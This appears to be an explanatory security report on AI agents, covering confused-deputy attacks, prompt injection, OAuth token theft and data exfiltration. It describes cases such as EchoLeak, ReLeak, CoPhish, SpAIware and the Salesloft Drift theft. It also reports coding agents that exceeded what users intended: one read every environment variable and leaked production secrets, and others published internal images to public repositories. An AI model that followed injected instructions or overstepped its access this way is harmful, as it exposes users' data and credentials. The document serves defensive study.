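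The classic account of this fault is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which he called a "nearly true story". It took place in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. One of the programs there was a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, where the statistics file was. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging information, and this led to the loss of the billing records:

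1. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for his debugging information.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote the debugging information over the billing records.

The user had no right to change the billing file. Hardy argued that the code that wrote the debugging information was not at fault, because it had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. A check for forbidden names would have needed updating whenever someone added another sensitive file. A ban on writing to the whole directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the user, but no way to specify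 which authority to use for a particular file.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this kind of authority ambient, meaning that a program uses it without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. The compiler only had to name a file, and the operating system checked the request against all of the compiler's permissions.

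Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability, in this sense, is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging file instead of typing a name. A user who had no capability for the billing file couldn't pass one to the compiler, which would prevent the attack. Tymshare had first tried a command that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two.

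In Dana's case, the stranger names the recipient and the account, and the assistant supplies the authority. The mail service receives a valid credential and sends the message, much as the operating system opened the billing file. On this view, the fault is that the application runs every call the model proposes with all of Dana's permissions. The remedy is to limit each action to the authority of the party that asked for it.

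Ambient authority is common in the software developers use to build agents. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether anyone has authorised a particular call with its recipient or amount. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain's standard code carried out a call that replaced the shop's payout account with an attacker's. Developers can add a check, and the same call failed once Mellafe Zuvic's own software compared the account with a list the shop controlled.

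### Can capabilities help a deputy that chooses?

In December 2025, David C proposed treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argued that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only make attacks less likely and limit the harm. He quoted a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

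The rule works well for Dana's original request. After reading the accountant's email, the assistant could learn one account number and send it to the accountant, which is all the task requires. After reading a stranger's email, it could do almost nothing. But if Dana asks the assistant to answer everything urgent in her inbox, it has to act for her after reading messages from everyone.

Whether capabilities can help in such a case depends on who decides how to use them. In Hardy's solution, a programmer decided in advance that the debugging routine would always use the user's capability and the statistics routine would always use the compiler's. Miller and colleagues, who compare capabilities to keys, say there can be no confusion "as long as the compiler uses each key for its intended purpose". They add that removing ambient authority makes this possible but does not guarantee it. A program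 that tries every key until one fits can still become a confused deputy. In an agent, the model chooses the tool and its arguments after it has read the stranger's email, so the attacker can influence that choice.

Suppose Dana asks only for an answer to her accountant. Before the model reads any mail, the application could issue capabilities to read the accountant's message, look up the savings account and reply to the accountant. If hostile text in that message led the model to propose an email to someone else, no capability would cover the call. If Dana instead asks for answers to all of today's mail, the application has to issue capabilities to reply to every sender, including the stranger, and to look up records that the replies might need. If the model then puts the account number in its reply to the stranger, it uses only capabilities issued for her request.

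Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that capabilities have this limit, using a small programming language. They count a program as safe if, for each protected location, the attacker either can't affect the final value or could have written that value himself. Capabilities stop an attacker from handing the program a reference to something he may not change, as Hardy's user did. They don't protect a program that already holds a capability for the protected location if the attacker can influence the value it writes or its choice between two values.

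Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities alone prevent every such attack only if the language is so restricted that it is useless for almost all practical purposes. A different method worked without those restrictions. It records which parties have influenced each value, including by affecting which branch the program takes, and checks that record before the program writes.

One of Rajani and colleagues' examples could represent SQL injection through a web server, so the same attack can be both code injection and a confused-deputy attack. Their proof also weakens David C's contrast, because capabilities never prevented every confused-deputy attack in classical systems. There is still a difference, because a programmer can inspect a compiler and repair the faulty step, but nobody can inspect and repair a model's response to every possible email.

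Capabilities can still limit the harm considerably. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tested CapScope, a system that divides a programming job among several agents and keeps each agent's capabilities separate and outside the model's context. Before any agent reads the project's files, a model proposes the most capabilities the job could require, based only on the user's request and the file names. Ordinary code then checks the proposal and freezes it. An agent that runs tests, for example, gets no capability to edit source code. If a test prints a malicious instruction to change a security key, the agent can read the instruction but can't carry it out.

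The attacker's intended action happened in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the three alternatives. The agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and between 68 and 72 without it, so the protection had little effect on repair completion in these tasks. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can still misuse any authority that its reader legitimately holds. CapScope differs from Hardy's solution because the model still refers to files by name and the application checks each name against a list.

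The confused-deputy view barely covers harm that requires no special authority. If a stranger's email makes the assistant give Dana a misleading summary, the stranger has reached only Dana, whom he was already allowed to email. Narisetty and colleagues point out that controls on an agent's actions do nothing to prevent this kind of harm.

Researchers also disagree about how broadly to apply the term "confused deputy". In Hardy's story, the compiler's own user caused the damage. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for similar cases, such as an employee who gets an agent to show him salaries he has no right to see, and they classify the stranger's email as indirect prompt injection. This report uses the term for both because in each case the application fails to check whether the party behind the request has the authority the action needs.

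### Social engineering

According to OpenAI's March 2026 account, early attacks could be as simple as adding an instruction for AI agents to a Wikipedia article. As models became less likely to obey such instructions, attackers began to place the instructions within a plausible story. OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It appears to follow up on a meeting about restructuring and lists several routine tasks. One is to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to what the email presents as a compliance system. The email also states that the assistant already has full authorisation. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

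This rate applies to one email combined with one request. The user had asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the assistant to check every source that might have information about the new employee process. The email seemed to be such a source, which probably made it more effective. It might have worked less often on an assistant with a narrower task.

On this view, the organisation's mistake is to rely on the judgement of an agent that deals with strangers. OpenAI makes this point by comparing the AI agent to a customer-service worker who may be deceived or threatened. Software limits the refunds the worker can give each customer, and other software flags emails that may be fraudulent. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human agent should have in a similar situation and giving the AI agent the same ones.

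The comparison helps with emails that contain nothing suspicious. OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary facts. For example, it can't check whether the accountant's firm has moved. Companies have long had this problem with fraudulent changes to suppliers' details, and they often guard against it by telephoning the supplier on a number they already have. Dana's application could similarly ask her before it sends financial data to a new address.

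People also have defences that models lack. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, describe a customer asking a drive-through worker for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker has instincts about risk, experience of how customers behave and training in the restaurant's procedures. If something seems wrong, she can stop and ask her manager, whereas a model tends to answer. These defences sometimes fail. In the 1990s and 2000s, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees.

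Schneier and Raghavan wrote in January 2026 that models regularly fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a third-grader. This is too broad for the best current models, since developers have since measured much lower attack success rates. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model will resist social engineering better than a person. But even a model with better judgement than a human clerk would be in a different situation from the clerk.

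An attacker can try many variations of a prompt injection on his own account, find one that works and send it to other people who use the product. The model may have no memory of attacks that failed in earlier conversations, and every copy of the same version has the same learned weights. Anyone who can write a sentence can attempt prompt injection, as Willison noted in 2022, and attackers can adapt examples that have worked for others. By contrast, a con artist who fails with one clerk may have alerted her, and the next clerk is a different person. Fraudsters also send mass emails to people, but the recipients differ in experience, and some of them warn others.

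Having many identical copies of a model helps defenders too. A developer can test the model against thousands of attacks before releasing it, and can later replace every copy it hosts, which is far quicker than retraining a workforce. David C adds that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. This works only if the attacker practises on a system the defender is watching.

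The social-engineering view also fits badly with attacks that would not persuade a person. Researchers can optimise a string of characters until a model responds to it, even if the string makes no sense to a human reader. Staff training doesn't cover such strings. The limits on refunds would still work, because they don't depend on why the agent made the wrong decision.

### What each view explains

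The code-injection view explains why the application can't rely on the model to ignore the stranger's orders. The model has no equivalent of a parser that fixes what counts as a command before the email arrives. If it had one, an emailed order to send the account number would fail, but the false notice about the accountant's address could still succeed.

Social engineering explains why the false notice works and why a filter is likely to miss it. A model with better judgement would fall for both emails less often. Unlike the comparison with a human employee, the code-injection view helps explain why one successful email may work again on thousands of other assistants, because it treats the model as a mechanism that an attacker can study and test.

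Of the three views, only the confused-deputy view explains why the model's mistake exposes Dana's account number. The application used her authority to send email to a recipient she had not chosen. Checking the recipient against addresses that Dana had approved would stop both emails, even if the model were fully deceived. The list has to come from Dana, not from the model's reading of her mail. Mellafe Zuvic points out that if a model sets the limits on its own calls, an injection that corrupts the call can corrupt the limits as well.

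Of these repairs, ordinary code can enforce only the check on recipients today. This is why David C and OpenAI both recommend limiting what a deceived agent can do, although David C starts from the confused deputy problem and OpenAI from a comparison with human employees. The check would not protect Dana from a misleading summary, or stop the assistant from sending her accountant something the accountant has no right to see.

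## Token theft and misuse of an agent's credentials

The mail service would send Dana's account number to a stranger whether the request came from her assistant or from a thief using a copy of the assistant's credential on his own computer. Dana's sent folder might look identical in both cases, but the fixes differ. Cancelling the credential shuts out the thief but does nothing about the email that misled the assistant.

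### How a service checks a credential

The simplest credential for a program is an API key. A service issues the key to a developer, who stores it with the program, and the program sends it with every request. NIST's blog post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, describes static API keys as giving broad access to a service without proving who is calling.

Dana's mailbox belongs to her and not to the developer, so the assistant needs some of her authority. She could hand over her password, but then the application could do everything she can do, and she could stop it only by changing the password. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegation, gives the application a token instead:

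1. The application sends Dana's browser to the mail company's authorisation server, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Dana logs in there and approves the list. The application never receives her password.
3. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the application with a one-time code.
4. The application trades the code for an access token and, usually, a refresh token.
5. The application sends the access token with each request to the mail service. When that token expires, the application uses the refresh token to get another without asking Dana again.

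The permissions Dana approves, such as reading mail but not deleting it, become the token's scope. The token's lifetime is how long it works, often about an hour for an access token and much longer for a refresh token.

The mail service checks that the access token is genuine and unexpired, and that its scope covers the request. With an ordinary bearer token, the service can check nothing else, because the token carries no cryptographic proof of who is presenting it, as NIST points out.

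The mail company, the application's operator or Dana can usually revoke a token before it expires. If the mail service checks every token against a central list, revocation takes effect immediately. Many services instead verify the token's signature without contacting the authorisation server. A revoked access token may then keep working until it expires, and revocation mainly stops the refresh token from producing new ones.

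### Four ways to lose control of a credential

| What happens | Boundary that fails | What revocation achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the agent's token and uses it elsewhere | Application to service: the service can't tell the thief from the application | Ends the thief's access, but he keeps whatever he has already taken |
| The token stays in place and the agent uses it for an attacker | Model to application: nothing checks whether Dana wanted the call | Stops the agent from working at all, and a replacement token is open to the same misuse |
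| The agent exposes a secret with no attacker involved | Private storage to a place with more readers | Removes the danger, if it comes before anyone uses the secret |
| A thief takes tokens from the company that runs the agent | The company's internal systems to the outside world | Ends access through every token that the company knows to revoke |

Prompt injection can let an attacker copy an agent's token if the agent can read its own credentials, as it could in Anthropic's early hosted service. Attackers can also steal tokens by deceiving the user instead of the agent. Harris (2025), in *Warning As New Attack Uses Copilot Studio Agents For OAuth Phishing*, reported a technique that researchers at Datadog Security Labs call CoPhish. Attackers built their own agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which hosts them on genuine Microsoft domains, and designed them to lead people into a malicious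 OAuth login.

An agent can misuse its own token even when nothing is wrong with the token. SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions. In the same session, the agent changes a customer's email address to one the attacker controls, then triggers a password reset. Every credential is narrowly scoped and short-lived, and every tool call passes validation. If the operator revokes the agent's token the next morning, the attacker still has the customer's account, because the reset gave the attacker a separate credential.

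### Secrets exposed without an attacker

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the computer's environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to programs, and leaked live secrets, including production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system. The assistant had also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. The headline presents this as the assistant's confession, but a model can give a fluent and wrong account of its own conduct, so such a statement needs to be checked against the logs.

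By the definitions used for Dana's two accountants, this assistant made a mistake, though nobody attacked it. A boundary also failed, because passwords moved from a place few people could read into the agent's working material. From there, they could end up with the model's provider, in the conversation history and in any log of the session. The owner has to replace the passwords, since deleting the conversation doesn't delete copies held elsewhere.

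Assistants can often read live secrets. The blog eve.gd (2026) explains that developers commonly put settings in a file called .env, which a program loads into its environment when it starts. Ideally the file would contain only test credentials, but many smaller services have no test mode, so developers use real ones. Experienced developers set their version-control software not to publish this file, but that setting covers only the one file, so it doesn't protect a secret that an assistant copies elsewhere.

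A safety feature can create extra copies of credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs certain commands. If the user tells it not to ask again, it saves the approved command, including any password the command contains. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way in 1,994 public GitHub repositories.

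The security company GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets exposed on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). Code changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets at twice the rate of those made by people alone. This doesn't establish that the assistants caused the difference, because the people who rely on them may be less experienced or may work on newer projects.

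### The Salesloft Drift theft

Salesloft sells software to sales teams, including an AI chat agent called Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept their own customer records, so Salesloft's systems held OAuth tokens for those accounts. In August 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that hackers had breached Salesloft and stolen access and refresh tokens associated with Drift. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

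*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the thieves did with the tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, querying records of users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched the data for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Google's investigators judged that this search was the main purpose of the theft.

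On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. This ended the thieves' access to Salesforce, but any cloud key pasted into a support case stayed valid until its owner found and replaced it. The thieves had also taken tokens for other services. On 28 August the investigators confirmed that these included tokens for Drift's email connection, which the thieves had used on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

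Nothing in this account involves prompt injection. The thieves would have gained as much from any other product that held the same tokens, so the case doesn't show how easily models are deceived. It is relevant to agents because they need access to be useful, and a company that hosts an agent for hundreds of customers can end up storing credentials for all of them. A customer could have lost its data even if it had tested the chat agent against every known injection.

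### When the attacker owns the agent

In November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers who used AI agents to steal credentials. The attackers used ARTEX, a framework in which language models direct the steps of an intrusion, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application uses such a secret to identify itself to an authorisation server. The secret is more useful to an attacker than a single access token, because whoever holds it may be able to obtain new tokens in the application's name. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organisations.

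Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that from 28 October Microsoft saw a single internet address signing in to several organisations with application credentials that were still valid. In one case, the attackers took more credentials and data from the victim's key vaults, which are cloud stores for secrets.

These agents served the people who ran them, so defences against prompt injection do not apply here. A model might refuse to take part, but the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that attackers mostly ran ARTEX on inexpensive Chinese models without observable guardrails against requests framed as security testing. The victims' own trust boundary failed when a working secret became publicly accessible.

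When attackers use agents, defenders have less time to revoke exposed credentials. According to the FBI, some intrusions with ARTEX went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and people with little technical skill could run several operations at once. A developer who accidentally publishes a key on Friday evening can't count on replacing it on Monday before anyone notices.

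### Making a stolen token less useful

Giving a token a narrow scope limits the damage from both theft and misuse. If Dana's token covers reading mail but not sending it, neither a thief nor an assistant misled by a hostile email can use it to write in her name. Had Drift's tokens covered only the records needed for a sales chat, the attackers might not have reached the support cases. But scopes are often coarse, and permission to send mail usually means permission to send it to anyone. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets an application request more exact permissions. Someone still has to know in advance what the agent will need. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), asks how to limit an agent's privileges to the minimum when its developers can't fully predict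 its actions.

Short-lived access tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends them in the *Authorization Security Considerations* of its 28 July 2026 revision. An hour may still be plenty of time to export a mailbox, however, and a thief who also has the refresh token, as in the Drift case, can keep getting new access tokens. For applications that can't keep a secret of their own, such as a program on a user's laptop, MCP therefore requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token each time the application uses it. If someone later presents the old one, the server can detect a possible theft. These measures don't hinder an attacker who works through the agent, because the application gives the agent a fresh token whenever it needs one.

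Audience restriction limits a token to the service it was issued for. Under MCP, an application has to name the intended service when it requests a token. Each MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, has to reject tokens issued for any other service. If Dana connects her assistant to a malicious weather service, that service can't use the token it receives to open her mailbox. The protection works only if the authorisation server supports it, and a thief can still use a stolen mail token at the mail service.

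The same reasoning lies behind MCP's rule against passing tokens through. Suppose Dana's assistant reaches her calendar through an MCP server run by a small company. If the server forwarded the assistant's token to the calendar service, the service couldn't distinguish the server's requests from the assistant's, and its limits and logs would apply to the wrong party. MCP requires the server to use a separate token, issued by the calendar service's own authorisation server. *ADR-005*, a design record for an open-source MCP server that works with the file-sharing software Nextcloud, reports that neither of the server's two existing token checks met the rule. Its developers decided to remove passthrough completely, even if that broke existing installations. The rule doesn't protect Dana if the small company is breached, because its server holds its own calendar token.

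Token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693, is one way to get that separate token. A program sends its current token to an authorisation server and asks for another. If Dana's assistant asks a second agent to find a free afternoon, the assistant could exchange her token for one that only allows reading the calendar. The new token can identify both Dana and the agent acting for her, so the calendar service can record who did what. But RFC 8693 also allows a token that identifies only Dana, and it doesn't guarantee that the new token will be narrower than the old one. Whom the new token identifies and what it allows depend on the authorisation server's policy.

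RFC 9449 goes further and ties a token to a key that the application holds. The method, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, has four steps:

1. The application creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
2. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token.
3. For each request, the application uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the web address, the time and a unique identifier.
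4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token.

A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it alone, because he can't sign new statements. NIST says this can mitigate many kinds of token theft. It doesn't help if the thief also copies the private key, or controls the computer and can make it sign for him. It also doesn't prevent an attacker from misusing the token without stealing it. When a hostile email leads the assistant to propose a call, the application signs the request like any other.

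MCP requires a similar proof for the one-time code in step 3 of the OAuth procedure. The application first generates a secret and sends the authorisation server a value derived from it. To redeem the code, the application must present the secret itself, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot redeem it.

These protections apply to tools that an agent reaches over the web. An earlier version of the Model Context Protocol made authorisation optional. It directed tool servers that communicate through a local channel, usually on the user's machine, to get their credentials from the environment, which is where the coding assistant in Udinmwen's report found live passwords.

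### Keeping the credential away from the model

Anthropic's vault and proxy and the design by Kenney and colleagues are both credential brokers, separate programs that attach credentials to requests so that the model never handles them. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes the setup that brokers replace, in which a coding agent runs with access to its user's files and credentials, and the commands the model chooses run without any check. Docker sells sandboxes that prevent the agent from accessing credentials. In comments to NIST, the company Project Navi proposed putting the untrusted agent, the broker and the program with real privileges in three separate containers.

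Suppose Dana's assistant has a broker and receives two hostile emails. The first asks the assistant to reply with its mail token. The model may try to comply, but it can't send the token because the token isn't in its context or in any file it can open. The second email asks for Dana's savings account number. The model proposes a lookup and a reply. These requests go to Dana's own records and mail services, so the broker attaches a credential to each, and the services accept both requests.

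The broker worked correctly both times. It matches credentials to destinations, and the second email changed only what the assistant asked those destinations to do. To refuse the reply, the broker would need a rule about who may learn the account number. Every authenticated request passes through the broker, so it would be a convenient place to enforce such a rule, but the protection would then come from the rule and not from hiding the token.

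SC Media's commentary proposes a check of this sort. Software outside the model combines the user's original request with a declared operation, signs the result and attaches it to the session. Each tool then refuses any call that doesn't match the declared operation. This would stop a request to summarise a PDF from ending in a password reset. Like capabilities, it would help Dana less when she asks the agent to answer all her mail. The signed record would also have to cover recipients and contents, and something would have to work these out from her one-sentence request before the model read any hostile text.

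A broker also protects only the secrets it holds. A password in one of Dana's old emails is ordinary text to the assistant, just as the cloud keys in the Salesforce support cases were ordinary data. An agent might even ask her for a password. NIST notes that an agent could do this through an MCP feature for requesting more input from the user, and that the protocol includes a warning against using the feature for sensitive information. A broker that serves many customers also collects their credentials in one place, which is what made Salesloft a valuable target.

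### Standards for agent identity

Many people give an agent their own password or run it under their own account. The service then can't distinguish the user's actions from the agent's, and the user can't shut the agent out without changing their own login. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

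The February 2026 draft by Booth and colleagues proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to show businesses how to do this with existing standards. Candidate standards include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. The draft consists largely of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie that action to a human's approval. It excludes agents from untrusted sources outside the organisation.

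The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a talk by one of the paper's authors. In November 2026 the project was still gathering comments. The NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence" and means AI, offered a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for government agencies and cloud providers, covers tokens in general. It warns of weaknesses in how systems protect, validate and revoke tokens, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*.

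The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the RFC standards, is working on identity and authorisation for programs that call other programs. Its WIMSE project covers the identity of programs that operate across several systems. A proposal called Transaction Tokens would carry the details of the original authorisation along the whole chain, so that each program receives no more authority than the one before it. SC Media's commentary mentions a further draft, on agents that cross from one organisation's systems into another's, and argues that all such work establishes who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for it. If Dana's assistant had a perfect identity and a valid delegation from her, the mail service could confirm that the assistant was hers, but not whether she had asked it to send the account number to the stranger.

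Consumers will probably wait longer than businesses for agents with narrow, short-lived credentials. NIST says that businesses can already issue such credentials by combining existing standards, but that a consumer's agent is harder to identify because the service it contacts has little control over it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is looking at ways to give agents their own means of logging in, bound to a user's identity. NIST describes that work as in its early phases.

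## Data exfiltration and intended disclosure

Data exfiltration is a transfer of data, caused by an attacker, to a party not entitled to it. The table compares it with the other ways Dana's savings account number might leave her assistant.

| | The recipient is entitled to the data | The recipient is not entitled to it |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker is involved | Intended disclosure: the accountant gets the number that Dana wanted to send | Accidental leakage: the assistant confuses two accountants with the same surname |
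| An attacker causes the transfer | Prompt injection without exfiltration: a stranger's email makes the assistant send the accountant the number again | Exfiltration: the stranger gets the number |

Attackers can exfiltrate data without prompt injection. In the Salesloft Drift case, they used stolen tokens to export customer records.

Accidental leakage can be as damaging as theft, but defences against attackers may not prevent it. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) reports that the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images in public repositories, including a utility company's billing records. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations, who had asked coding agents to show reviewers what a visual change looked like. Until 1 September 2026, GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach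 images to a request for review, so the agents put the screenshots in separate public repositories, usually under the developer's own account. Within a week, more than a dozen agents at one software company saved this method as a file of instructions to follow on every task.

Glow sells software to prevent this and hasn't published how it found or counted the images, but it did reproduce the behaviour with Claude Code in a lab test. The developers had wanted to show the images to a few colleagues, and the agents made them public. A filter for hostile instructions would have found nothing, because there were no hostile instructions. A rule against publishing company images would have stopped the agents, as well as an attacker who tried the same route.

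### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which means any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

Dana's assistant can read strangers' text, access her private data and communicate with outsiders. If it couldn't read strangers' text, a stranger couldn't make it look up her account number. If it had no private data, he could still make it write to him, but he would learn nothing about Dana. If it couldn't communicate with outsiders, the model might put the account number in a summary, but only Dana would see it.

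External communication includes more than email. When an agent requests a web page, the address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Willison also counts loading an image and giving the user a link to click as external communication.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves, for a small example, that an agent can be secure with either of two tools alone but leak data when it has both. In the example, an agent looks up its user's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The agent is secure if its only tool reads the inbox or fetches web pages, but with both tools, a single hostile email can make it leak the number. A company that tested each tool separately could therefore approve both and still deploy an agent that leaks.

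One tool can supply several of the capabilities. A mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish changes that anyone can see. Removing a capability may therefore mean giving up part of a useful tool. Dana's assistant needs all three capabilities even to answer her accountant, so the trifecta describes her risk but not how to do the task safely.

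Untrusted content can also persist after the user closes the page it came from. Dongol models SpAIware, a 2024 attack in which a document or web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. Later conversations loaded that memory, and ChatGPT then sent the user's messages to the attacker through its answers. An agent with long-term memory may therefore be exposed even in a new conversation where it opens no outside page.

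Willison lists 17 cases of such attacks on products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This fix is attractive because the product can still access data and read outside text. But people who combine tools from different suppliers have no single vendor to make the fix for them. Willison also wrote that an attacker could "easily trick" an agent with all three capabilities. That describes the models of 2025 better than the best current ones, which resist most attempts. An attempt that succeeds can still reach the same data.

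The trifecta covers only data theft. To delete Dana's mail, an attacker needs the assistant to read his text and have a delete tool, but he doesn't need a way to send data out. To obtain a false payment, he might send an invoice with his own bank details to an agent that can pay bills, without learning anything private. Removing external communication would protect Dana's account number but not her mail, and it would stop a false payment only if the payment tool were removed too.

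### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material it retrieves from their mailboxes, files, internal sites and chats. Only people inside an organisation can use it, but almost anyone can email them, so Copilot may retrieve a stranger's message. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), researchers at Aim Security discovered in January 2025 that such a message could cause Copilot to send internal data to the sender. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

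*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) says that the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, any documents and messages that Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. "Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the attacker's email or click a link. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, but the attacker could write the email to match many likely questions.

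Microsoft had placed checks at two boundaries, and both failed. A classifier meant to keep injected instructions from reaching the model missed the email. The attack also got around controls that removed external links from Copilot's answers and limited where the page could load content from. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes the result as data theft by a remote attacker who had no account and used a single email.

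Ravia argues that the central fault lay between these checks. He calls it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. His account fits the confused-deputy view.

The definition depends heavily on what counts as consent. Suppose an employee asks Copilot to draft a reply to a customer who wants to know the price of 40 chairs. The customer's email determines which line of the internal price list the model uses, as the employee would want. She has consented to the task, but not explicitly to the use of that line.

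According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The vulnerability had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

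Researchers have since found other ways to get data out of the same product. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported an attack that required a single click. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more that required no clicks. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, whose AI research team was formerly Aim's. According to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that ran in an isolated environment. The code could send data out even though Microsoft's documentation said that the environment blocked outbound traffic.

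Microsoft fixed the three ReLeak flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no attacks that used them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers' opinion that "too little progress has been made". Cato has an interest in expressing that opinion because it sells protection for AI systems. But the three separate routes suggest that attackers can look for another way to extract data after one is blocked, as long as Copilot reads strangers' mail alongside internal documents.

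### Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported ForcedLeak, an Agentforce weakness that Ravia described as a variant of EchoLeak. Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses. In April 2026, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) summarised findings by Capsule Security, which had used public forms to extract corporate data from Agentforce and from Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft released patches.

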